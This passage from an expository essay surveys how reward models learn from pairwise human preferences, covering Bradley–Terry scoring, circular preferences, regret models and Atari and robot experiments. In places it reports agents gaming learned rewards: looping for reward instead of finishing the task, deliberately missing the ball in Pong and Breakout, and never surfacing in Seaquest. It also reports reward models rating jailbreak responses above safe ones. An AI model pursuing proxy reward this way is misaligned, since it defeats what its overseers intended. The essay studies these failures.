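Their remedy is to ask for an amount of money. The labeller picks the better response and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, y′ the better response and y the worse one, training minimises

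$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each, even if they are on different prompts. The loss is also lowest at a finite gap between two scores, so a single label can't push them apart indefinitely. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this method finds the best available model. They assume that the stated amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying.

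Five labellers provided more than 25,000 of these judgements. They reported anecdotally that each one took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. One stated amount was 6.34, for a full explanation of common data structures over a spreadsheet error message. Another was 0.13, for the more formal of two accurate answers about the nuclear family. A model trained on the payments predicted them on held-out examples with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. The payments therefore contain information that Bradley–Terry had not recovered from the choices. But both models were scored against the payments themselves, so the test can't show that the payments measure importance.

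In a better test, labellers said which of two whole models they preferred. The models differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to compare. Across 401 cases, training on payments selected the preferred model 90% of the time and training on choices 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% for payments and 33% for choices.

Whitfill and Slocum then fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on each kind of label:

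| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on payments did better on substance and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both models performed close to chance overall, and the figures have no error bars. They also depend heavily on β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the figures in the top row became 50% and 65%, and with β at 0.25 both were 34%. Training on payments kept its advantage on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings. In a separate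 simulation, a reward model supplied the exact size of every difference, and training on the sizes achieved 50% more reward than training on the choices. That result estimates the benefit of perfect information about size, which people can't supply.

The labellers never had to pay the amounts they stated, so they could name large figures freely. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which finds that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. On a small set of examples that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. To make the labellers comparable, the researchers divided each one's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. The evidence that it helps to know how strong preferences are is therefore better than the evidence that stated payments measure this well.

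A game score does not have this problem within a single game, because every point counts the same wherever the agent earns it. The problem returns when an agent trains on several games at once, because the scores do not determine how many points in Video Pinball are worth one point in Pong.

### Risk

Yu's gamble gains 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 20. It wins 90% of its comparisons with a sure 0 but averages −1.1. If the rare loss were 5, the gamble would average +0.4 and be worth taking. It breaks even at a loss of 9. The comparisons are the same in every case, because each one records only which outcome was better, not by how much.

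A reward model can fit a person's preferences between outcomes and still train the wrong policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove this with a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is the better choice if the prize is 11, when it averages +0.5, but not if the prize is 9, when it averages −0.5. A judge who always prefers the outcome with more reward ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases. A reward model that puts the prize at 9 when it is really 11 would therefore fit every answer but train a policy to choose the safe action when the risky one is better.

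People can show how much more they value one outcome than another by comparing gambles instead of outcomes, an idea from the utility theory that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose a judge of Ms. Pac-Man is indifferent between a guaranteed pellet and a 25% chance of a ghost, with an empty corridor otherwise. If the corridor is worth nothing, a ghost is worth four pellets. Comparing gambles is harder than comparing two clips, because the judge has to think about probabilities.

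The randomness can also come from the agent. Yu generated 300 small tasks in which every action has a fixed result, and gave the agent a policy that chose its later actions at random. The comparison-based update ranked 107 of 5,011 pairs of actions (about 2%) in the wrong order. Yu warns that comparisons alone will give too little weight to rare large losses.

A game score avoids this problem if the agent averages the raw points, but not if the points are clipped. Clipping records every loss as −1, so Yu's gamble averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and looks much better than a sure 0. This average equals the gamble's win rate minus its loss rate, so the clipped score gives the agent exactly the same information as comparisons would.

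### Preferences that go round in a circle

Three judges rank three answers from best to worst. Anna's order is A, B, C; Ben's is B, C, A; and Carla's is C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

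A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which averages to a half. When every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the judges had voted at random.

One person can have circular preferences too. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from May (1954). Someone compares robots on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. If the robots' rankings on those features rotate like the judges' rankings, the person's preferences form a circle. They would choose the same robot from each pair 100% of the time, but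 Bradley–Terry would still predict 50%.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition under which scores can reproduce a set of choices. It must be possible to assign each item a positive number so that the odds of preferring one item to another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds around any cycle of three items then multiply to 1. For the three judges, the odds are 2 to 1 at each step, so they multiply to 8.

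Data can fail this condition even when the preferences aren't circular. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 80% of the time. Multiplying the odds around the triangle gives 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4. If every pair comes up equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks the three correctly but predicts about 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 87% for A over C, instead of 80% for each.

When no scores fit people's preferences exactly, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to people's actual ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this model minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The scores therefore depend on which pairs people compared. If nobody had compared A with C, the model would predict 94% for that pair, as before.

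More data doesn't remove this error. Pukdee and colleagues tested two sets of synthetic preferences among 16 items, one that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and one altered so that it didn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first set and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. In both cases the learned scores moved towards the best available ones.

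The same analysis shows that a Bradley–Terry model can always represent the data if the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the probability that the preferred source produces it divided by the probability that the rejected source does. Pairs like those for Olmo 3, with one response from a large model and one from a small model, come close to meeting this condition. A good fit to such pairs is weak evidence about human preference, because the score measures how much more typical a response is of the large model than of the small one. Pairs made by editing a bad response into a good one are likely to violate the independence condition.

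Colaço Carr and colleagues give up the score altogether and train on the preferences themselves. In what they call a Markov decision contest, a number M(z, z′) states how strongly someone prefers one moment of behaviour, z, to another, z′. It is negative if they prefer z′. Ordinary rewards are a special case in which M is the difference between two rewards, and that requires the preferences to add up:

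$$M(A,C) = M(A,B) + M(B,C)$$

Circular preferences can't meet this condition. A policy is optimal in a contest if people, on average, don't prefer any other policy's long-run behaviour to its own. With the three judges, the optimal policy gives each answer a third of the time. Always giving A would lose to always giving C, as always playing rock loses to always playing paper.

Earlier methods of this kind had guarantees only for tasks of a fixed, finite length, and the best policy might have had to depend on everything that had happened so far. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the current situation does just as well, provided its long-run behaviour is the same wherever it starts. Finding the best such policy takes little more computation than in an ordinary reward problem. With 10 situations and 4 actions, there are over a million fixed policies, but their exact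 method solves a set of linear constraints with 51 variables.

They also tested an approximate version on 13 simulated robot-control tasks, most of them 2,048 steps long. On 12 of the 13, its confidence interval for learning efficiency was above or overlapped with that of an earlier method, though an overlap is weaker evidence than a clear win. Eleven of the tasks used preferences computed from an ordinary reward, and two had circular preferences. A program supplied the preferences in every task, so the method's performance with human judges is unknown.

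If one outcome has a higher game score than a second, and the second has a higher score than a third, the first also has a higher score than the third. But comparing strategies by how often they outscore each other can produce a circle. For example, three strategies might each earn one of three scores with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third five times in nine, and the third beats the first five times in nine. All three average 5 points, so training an agent on average score would favor none of them, while training it to beat its latest opponent could make it cycle through them indefinitely.

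### Judges with different aims

Reward models usually train on everyone's answers together, with no label for who gave each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an answer but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's identity, the day of the week or the way someone read the instructions.

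They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks the options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule, and here it means the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. Its results can be surprising. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
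|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, yet the reward model gives B the highest score. That could be a reasonable compromise, as nobody ranks B last. But B leads only because C is in the data, and A would score higher if people compared only A and B.

The rule also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the trained model, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank first.

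Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it adds an average of 9.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out. If the 20% gained only 2 units, leaving it out would be right, but the comparisons would be the same. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

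Pooling does no harm when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. This includes cases where judges share aims and make unsystematic errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest that giving extreme preferences less weight could help, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

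Pooling comparisons can also mix answers to different questions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, judges chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. The combined model had to give each response one score, with no information about which question the judges had answered.

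Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the judges' criteria conflict. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The criteria behind the labels still mattered in a 2026 study by Pukdee and colleagues, who trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general instructions. The models trained on the Anthropic data and on another set that emphasised safety were right about 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 78% and 82% for those trained on the two general sets. The model that scored 82% was trained on the dataset that also supplied the test questions.

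One rule awards all the points in a game, so the score doesn't depend on which unseen judge is scoring. If an event that the agent can't see changes the score, averaging the raw points still counts the change in proportion to its size. But the game's designer, not its players, decided how to weigh the different aims.

### What people judge when they compare clips

Even a single judge with a single aim can find the question "Which clip is better?" ambiguous. For example, two clips might each show a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car that was about to crash only gets scraped. Only the scrape has reduced the total reward so far, so the first clip has the higher total, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

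Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible play, which they call its regret. If every action has a fixed result, this is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big)$$

V* is the return the best policy would earn from a given situation onwards. The formula compares the return achievable at the start of the clip with the reward the agent collected during it plus the return still achievable at the end. The probability of preferring one clip follows the same logistic curve as before, but uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward.

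In a maze where each step has a reward of −1, two clips begin 5 steps from the exit. In one clip the agent takes 2 steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes 2 steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

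*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit comparisons of behaviour equally well, even with infinite data. The paper also analyses when this ambiguity matters, which depends on how the reward is used. The ambiguity does no harm if the functions lead to the same policy.

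Knox and colleagues identify cases in which reward functions that produce the same preferences lead to different policies. In one, the reward functions differ by a constant added to the reward at every step. Another arises when clips are shorter than the choices that matter. Suppose an agent can fall into a pit at once, for a reward of −1, or take two steps to safety. If clips are one step long, a perfectly consistent judge prefers either safe step to the pit, whether each step's reward is −0.4 or −0.6. But the safe route totals −0.8 in the first case, which is better than the pit, and −1.2 in the second, which is worse. One-step clips also can't reveal the discount factor. Language model developers usually treat a whole response as one step, which is harmless if the response ends the episode.

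If people judge by regret, these ambiguities no longer affect which policy is best. Clips containing only optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have more. With unlimited comparisons, the top-ranked clips therefore contain exactly the actions an optimal policy may take, so we don't need to know how much better one clip is than another. For example, if the choice is between a safe 0 and an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, someone who judges by regret prefers a lost gamble to the safe result, because gambling was the right decision.

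The regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true where the judge has little expertise. The extra information, beyond how the outcomes rank, comes from the judge's knowledge of the task, so a judge who doesn't know the best move can't provide it. The model also assumes that people don't give credit for luck, as they might when someone buys a winning lottery ticket.

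Knox and colleagues tested the two models by collecting online workers' preferences in a game where a delivery vehicle crosses a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, with small gains and losses along the way. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the reward functions learned with it generally produced policies that did better on the task. The evidence comes from one simple game in which every move has a predictable result.

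Regret is the sum, over a clip's steps, of how much worse each action was than the best one available. If people do judge by regret, existing methods may be learning these shortfalls instead of a reward, because they train a network on the assumption that people compare summed rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of treating the shortfalls as rewards. A perfect estimate of the shortfalls would still be useful, since an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the smallest shortfall at each step, without looking ahead.

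The dispute is still open, partly for practical reasons. Calculating regret requires estimating the best possible play under the current reward function, and updating that estimate whenever the function changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on it. Some later methods avoid the calculation by learning a policy directly from the preferences. For chatbots, the choice of model may make little difference. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both clips begin in the same situation, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance events. Two complete responses to one prompt roughly meet these conditions.

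An agent trained on a game score doesn't face this ambiguity. If the car hits the wall a second later, the penalty arrives then, and the agent learns to predict it from the earlier frames. The simulated judge that Christiano and colleagues used also avoided the ambiguity, because it added up the points in each clip, as the summed-reward model assumes. Human judges may compare clips on some other basis, so an agent can learn well from the simulated judge and less well from people even if the people make no mistakes.

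## Experiments that hide the game score from the agent

In theory, comparisons discard information, but the theory doesn't show how much this affects an agent's performance. Researchers can measure the effect on a task that already has a score. They hide the score from the agent, train it on comparisons, and then use the score to evaluate the trained policy. A second agent, trained on the score, serves as the benchmark.

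### Hiding the score

Christiano and colleagues ran this experiment in 2017 on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. Atari games show the score on the screen, and a neural network could learn to read it even with the reward withheld, so the researchers blacked out the score area in all seven games. They also covered the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

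They also hid the ends of episodes from the agent. In the Atari games other than Pong, the simulated judge instead counted a penalty whenever a game ended, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the judge's answers.

For the robots, the researchers also removed the standard score's penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, because a person can't see torque in a video. The hidden score then contained only things that a viewer had some chance of judging.

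The contractors who compared clips also knew roughly what the score counted. They played each Atari game for five minutes before they started, and their instructions listed good and bad events, such as passing cars in Enduro. They had to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judge only what the clips showed, and ignore how many lives the agent had left. These rules encourage people to add up the events in a clip, and the reward model is built on the assumption that they do. The human results therefore measure how well people can pass on a goal that someone has already explained to them.

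### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a many-legged robot called Ant run. For each task, people made 700 comparisons, about 35 to 60 minutes of work. The simulated judge made 350, 700 or 1,400.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. People's answers were typically only a little less useful than the simulated judge's, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task. But each human result comes from a single run, and on two of the tasks the human judge was one of the researchers.

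With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is surprising, since the comparisons contained no information beyond the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that high reward usually follows, so the agent is rewarded earlier. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the improvement may have come from a change in the relative scale of the rewards or from their use of a bonus for varied behaviour.

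On Ant, human comparisons clearly beat simulated ones. The researchers had told people to prefer the robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less than the instructions did, so part of the human advantage came from how the instructions were written.

### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game, with more mixed results. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the score. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents got near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched training on the score. The Breakout agent scored about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

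In most games, agents trained on people's answers did as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues list three possible causes of the shortfall: mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and contractors working at uneven rates, which bunched the comparisons around a few stages of training. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a summary for general readers, says the method failed completely in a couple of games and names Qbert and Breakout.

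In Enduro, however, the agent trained on human preferences ended up well ahead of one that used the same learning algorithm on the game's points. An agent that drives at random rarely passes a car, so it rarely learns from the score that passing is good. Training with the simulated judge had the same problem because the judge's preferences were based on that score. People tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another, so their agent was already learning before it could overtake.

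The comparisons weren't expensive. The researchers estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and that about five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

### Why a person's judgement can teach better than points

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains results like Enduro by saying that the person sometimes shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the game's. Shaping means adding rewards for progress to make a task easier to learn. Done carelessly, it changes which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues described a safe way of doing it in 1999:

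$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here φ is any function that rates how promising a situation is. The agent gets extra reward when it moves to a more promising situation and a penalty when it moves to a less promising one. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, so these additions don't change which policies are best.

In the maze from the discussion of regret, the agent starts five steps from the exit and loses 1 point for every step. The plain reward is −1 whichever way it moves, so it learns nothing about direction until it happens to reach the exit. Suppose φ is the best return still achievable, which is −5 at the start, −4 one step closer and −6 one step further away. Without discounting, adding the change in φ to the reward gives −1 − 4 + 5 = 0 for a step towards the exit and −1 − 6 + 5 = −2 for a step away, so the agent can immediately tell a good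 move from a bad one.

These shaped rewards are the negative regret of each move, which is what a reward model learns if people judge clips by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers this as a reason why the usual method works so well despite describing people's choices poorly. The argument is exact only if the model learns these values perfectly. In practice, its estimate for the best move in some situation may be above the correct value of zero. If those errors give a positive total around a loop, an agent can get more learned reward by repeating the loop than by finishing the task.

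In Enduro, the contractors seem to have judged progress even though they had instructions to judge events. But people can also shape a reward badly, and several cases of this appeared in the next round of Atari experiments.

### What happens when parts of the method are removed

Christiano and colleagues also tested variations of their method with simulated feedback, so that human error couldn't affect the results. In one variation, the simulated judge reported the total reward in each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that total.

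On the robot tasks, the model trained on comparisons did much better than the one trained on totals, even though totals contain strictly more information. The researchers think this is probably because the rewards varied greatly in scale, which made the totals hard to predict, whereas predicting a comparison requires only their order. In Atari they had clipped the rewards, so the model had to predict little more than their sign. There, comparisons and totals gave very different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

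This is the paper's cleanest comparison between learning from the order of clips and learning from the size of their totals, because both signals describe clips by the same rule. But I think the result reflects what a network can easily learn, and the totals might have worked better than the order if their scale had been handled better.

The researchers tried comparing single frames instead of clips only on the robot tasks, where getting the same result would have taken far more comparisons. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and for longer clips, the time they took to judge grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip length at which this growth had begun.

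There is less support for using several reward networks. Choosing the pairs on which the networks disagreed most led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. The follow-up study stopped using several networks because they did no better than random choice and slowed down updates to the reward model.

### Nine games, with demonstrations added

That follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), kept six of the seven games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent can wander for a very long time before it scores. If every clip shows an agent achieving nothing, a judge can't usefully compare them.

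Their solution was to train the agent first to imitate recordings of an expert player, and then on a reward model fitted to comparisons of its own play. In some runs the researchers also created comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the researchers' assumed rate of 750 an hour.

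Without the recordings, agents trained on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. With the recordings, agents did better than pure imitation in most games, though clearly not in Private Eye. They could also outperform the expert. In Pong, the agent won by 19 points, while the expert lost by an average of 8.

Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents with ones that had the same recordings and the true score:

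| Game | Trained on simulated comparisons | Trained on the score | Share of the score-trained result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | higher |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% |
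| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% |

Learning from comparisons did worse than learning from the score in seven of the nine games, sometimes by a lot. Ibarz and colleagues consider this unfair because the comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's steps, while the score covered all of them. They expect that an agent allowed to see the score equally rarely would do very badly. So the table shows how learning from comparisons performs with as many as people could realistically supply, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing the sizes of rewards.

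In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, and must surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, and Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons. One is a side effect of the experiment's design, which hid episode endings from the agent. The extra shooting time it gained by staying down outweighed the small penalty for losing a game. The other is the loss of information about the size of rewards, which theory predicts. The comparisons failed to convey how much more the game rewards bringing a full load of divers to the surface than shooting enemies. The model can learn such a difference only if it happens to see pairs that link the two rewards through others in between.

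The results also depend on the learning algorithm. In Enduro, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 with simulated comparisons, while Ibarz and colleagues used a variant of DQN that scored 1,600 without any recordings. The earlier advantage of human judges in that game was therefore over an agent that explored poorly, and it may not hold for agents that explore well. In Beamrider, the newer algorithm did worse, scoring 3,000 against the older one's 10,000.

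The agent scored higher with human judges than with the simulated one only in Beamrider, again probably because of helpful shaping. It did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The human judges made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. Preferences that looked sensible also caused failures. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes missed the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although death doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became too cautious to explore.

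People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These preferences trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere, although what looks like the same kind of shaping worked in Enduro. Ng's formula avoids this problem because it takes away as much reward for leaving a promising situation as it gives for reaching one, but nothing makes a person's preferences balance in that way.

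### Comparisons and scores at the same moments

In the experiments above, the agent received the score at every step but comparisons only occasionally. Yu tried to remove that difference in a single-author preprint, in a draft dated November 2026. Yu used six small simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making two kinds of robot run. For the main claims, Yu wrote down the tests and decision rules before the runs and trained each agent at least ten times from different random starts, compared with one to five times in the earlier work.

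One agent learned from win rates within groups of eight attempts. A program computed these rates at every step from the hidden score each attempt had yet to earn. Another agent used GRPO to learn from the actual score totals at the same steps. A third used PPO, a standard algorithm that trains on the scores and uses a second network to predict future returns. The table gives final scores with 95% confidence intervals.

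| Task | Comparisons | Scores, same moments | Scores, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 262 ± 4 | 252 ± 13 | 235 ± 18 (longer run) |
| Hopper | 1,881 ± 414 | 1,914 ± 417 | 1,761 ± 302 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 ± 162 | 1,622 ± 208 | 4,488 ± 1,026 |

Yu found no significant difference between the first two columns on any of the four tasks tested (the fourth is Acrobot, where an agent swings up a jointed arm), but this doesn't prove that they are equal. Yu also tested whether the gap was smaller than 10% of the score-trained agent's improvement over random play, and could confirm this only on LunarLander. Results on the other three tasks varied too much between runs to tell.

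On HalfCheetah, PPO trained on the true reward scored three times as high as the agent trained on comparisons. Most of that gap can't come from losing the sizes of the score differences, because the agent given the actual totals was just as far behind. Adding a second network trained on comparisons, as described earlier, raised the score to 2,196. Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons and running PPO on it gave 2,371. That reward model predicted 99% of the comparisons correctly, but its agent scored only about half as high as PPO on the true reward, so learning from comparisons may still lower performance somewhat.

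How often the agent received a signal mattered much more than whether the signal was based on comparisons or score totals. In shorter HalfCheetah runs, an agent that received one signal per attempt scored −39 with comparisons and 2 with score totals. When it received a signal at every step, it scored 1,094 with comparisons and 1,123 with score totals.

Training a reward model on comparisons isn't always better than training the agent directly on win rates. On LunarLander, the reward model could account for only about 70% of the comparisons, and its agent scored 205, against 262 for the agent trained on win rates. Noise in the answers could change which method worked better. When Yu flipped a random 25% of the answers, the plain win-rate agent's score fell from 262 to 70, while the version with the second network still scored 259. The same share of errors did almost no harm when they were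 mainly on near-ties, as the theory predicted.

Yu also cut the number of comparisons. Comparing all eight attempts at every tenth step takes about 10% of the full number, and the plain agent kept 99% of its HalfCheetah result and all of its LunarLander result. Comparing each attempt once at every step took slightly more comparisons, but the agent kept only 81% of its HalfCheetah result. The version with the second network kept only 77% of its HalfCheetah result, even with all eight attempts compared at every tenth step.

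With 28 pairs in each group, a HalfCheetah run of 3 million steps has about 10 million possible comparisons, so ten per cent is still about a million. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons from a person for their version of the task. A judge who ranks all eight attempts in a group at once supplies 28 comparisons, but the run would still need about 37,500 rankings, so the judge has to be a program or another AI.

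### A requirement that the score leaves out

Yu's last experiment did use an AI judge, a small language model that read text descriptions of each landing. The task was LunarLander with one extra demand, that the craft finish on the left half of the pad. The ordinary score ignores this. Yu wrote a second score that includes it, partly to train other agents for comparison:

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, if it didn't crash |
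|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Score with the extra demand | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Comparisons computed from that score | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Comparisons from the AI judge | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The agents learned the extra requirement from the judge in all five runs, but they flew poorly. Many hovered or sat on the ground until time ran out. Early in training, nearly every attempt ended in a crash, and the judge did little better than guess when ranking two similar crashes.

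In an earlier attempt, every landing ended in a crash. Yu had checked beforehand that the judge could tell left from right, which it did 98% of the time, but not whether it could tell a bad crash from a near miss. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground. Adding these details produced the results in the table. The landing rate was below the minimum Yu had set in advance for doing more runs, so this promising pilot study stopped at five.

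### The score has to exist first

Most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that read a score, so at least one reward function is certain to fit them. This isn't true of the circular preferences that Colaço Carr and colleagues study, so a simulated judge of this kind can't test those cases.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) simulates preference answers by sampling them from a Bradley–Terry model based on the hidden return, and describes this as standard practice for controlled evaluation. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model therefore matches, by construction, the way the answers were generated.

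Using human judges avoids this problem, but grading their agents by the game score creates another. The people who marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge may have wanted a careful player. Their agent failed by the game's score, but the experiment can't show whether they conveyed their goal badly or had a different goal from the game's. Yu similarly concludes that, apart from the pilot with the AI judge, the results show that an agent can learn without being given the sizes of rewards, but leave open whether it can learn a task for which nobody could have written a reward.

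## Experiments on judges who compare two things or score one

A program that reads a hidden game score can report each clip's score or pick the higher-scoring of two clips, and its answers never conflict. People and AI judges have no such score to read, so their accuracy may depend on whether they are asked to score one clip or compare two.

In principle, scores should be better to collect than comparisons. Scores for ten essays are enough to work out the winner of all 45 pairs. According to the data processing inequality from information theory, no operation on data can add information about the thing being measured, so comparisons worked out from scores can't contain more information than the scores.

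This argument for asking for scores holds only if people compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* whether sorted scores match direct comparisons.

### Seven tasks in both formats

The researchers posted seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and 100 people did each one. Each person randomly got either a version that asked for numbers or a version that asked which of two items had the larger number. In the circle task, for example, some people estimated what fraction of a box a circle filled, and others picked the circle that filled more of its box.

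To measure both formats the same way, the researchers turned the numerical answers into comparisons. They took each person's answers to consecutive questions, checked which was larger, and counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
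| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so their "errors" are the rate at which people disagreed with each other.

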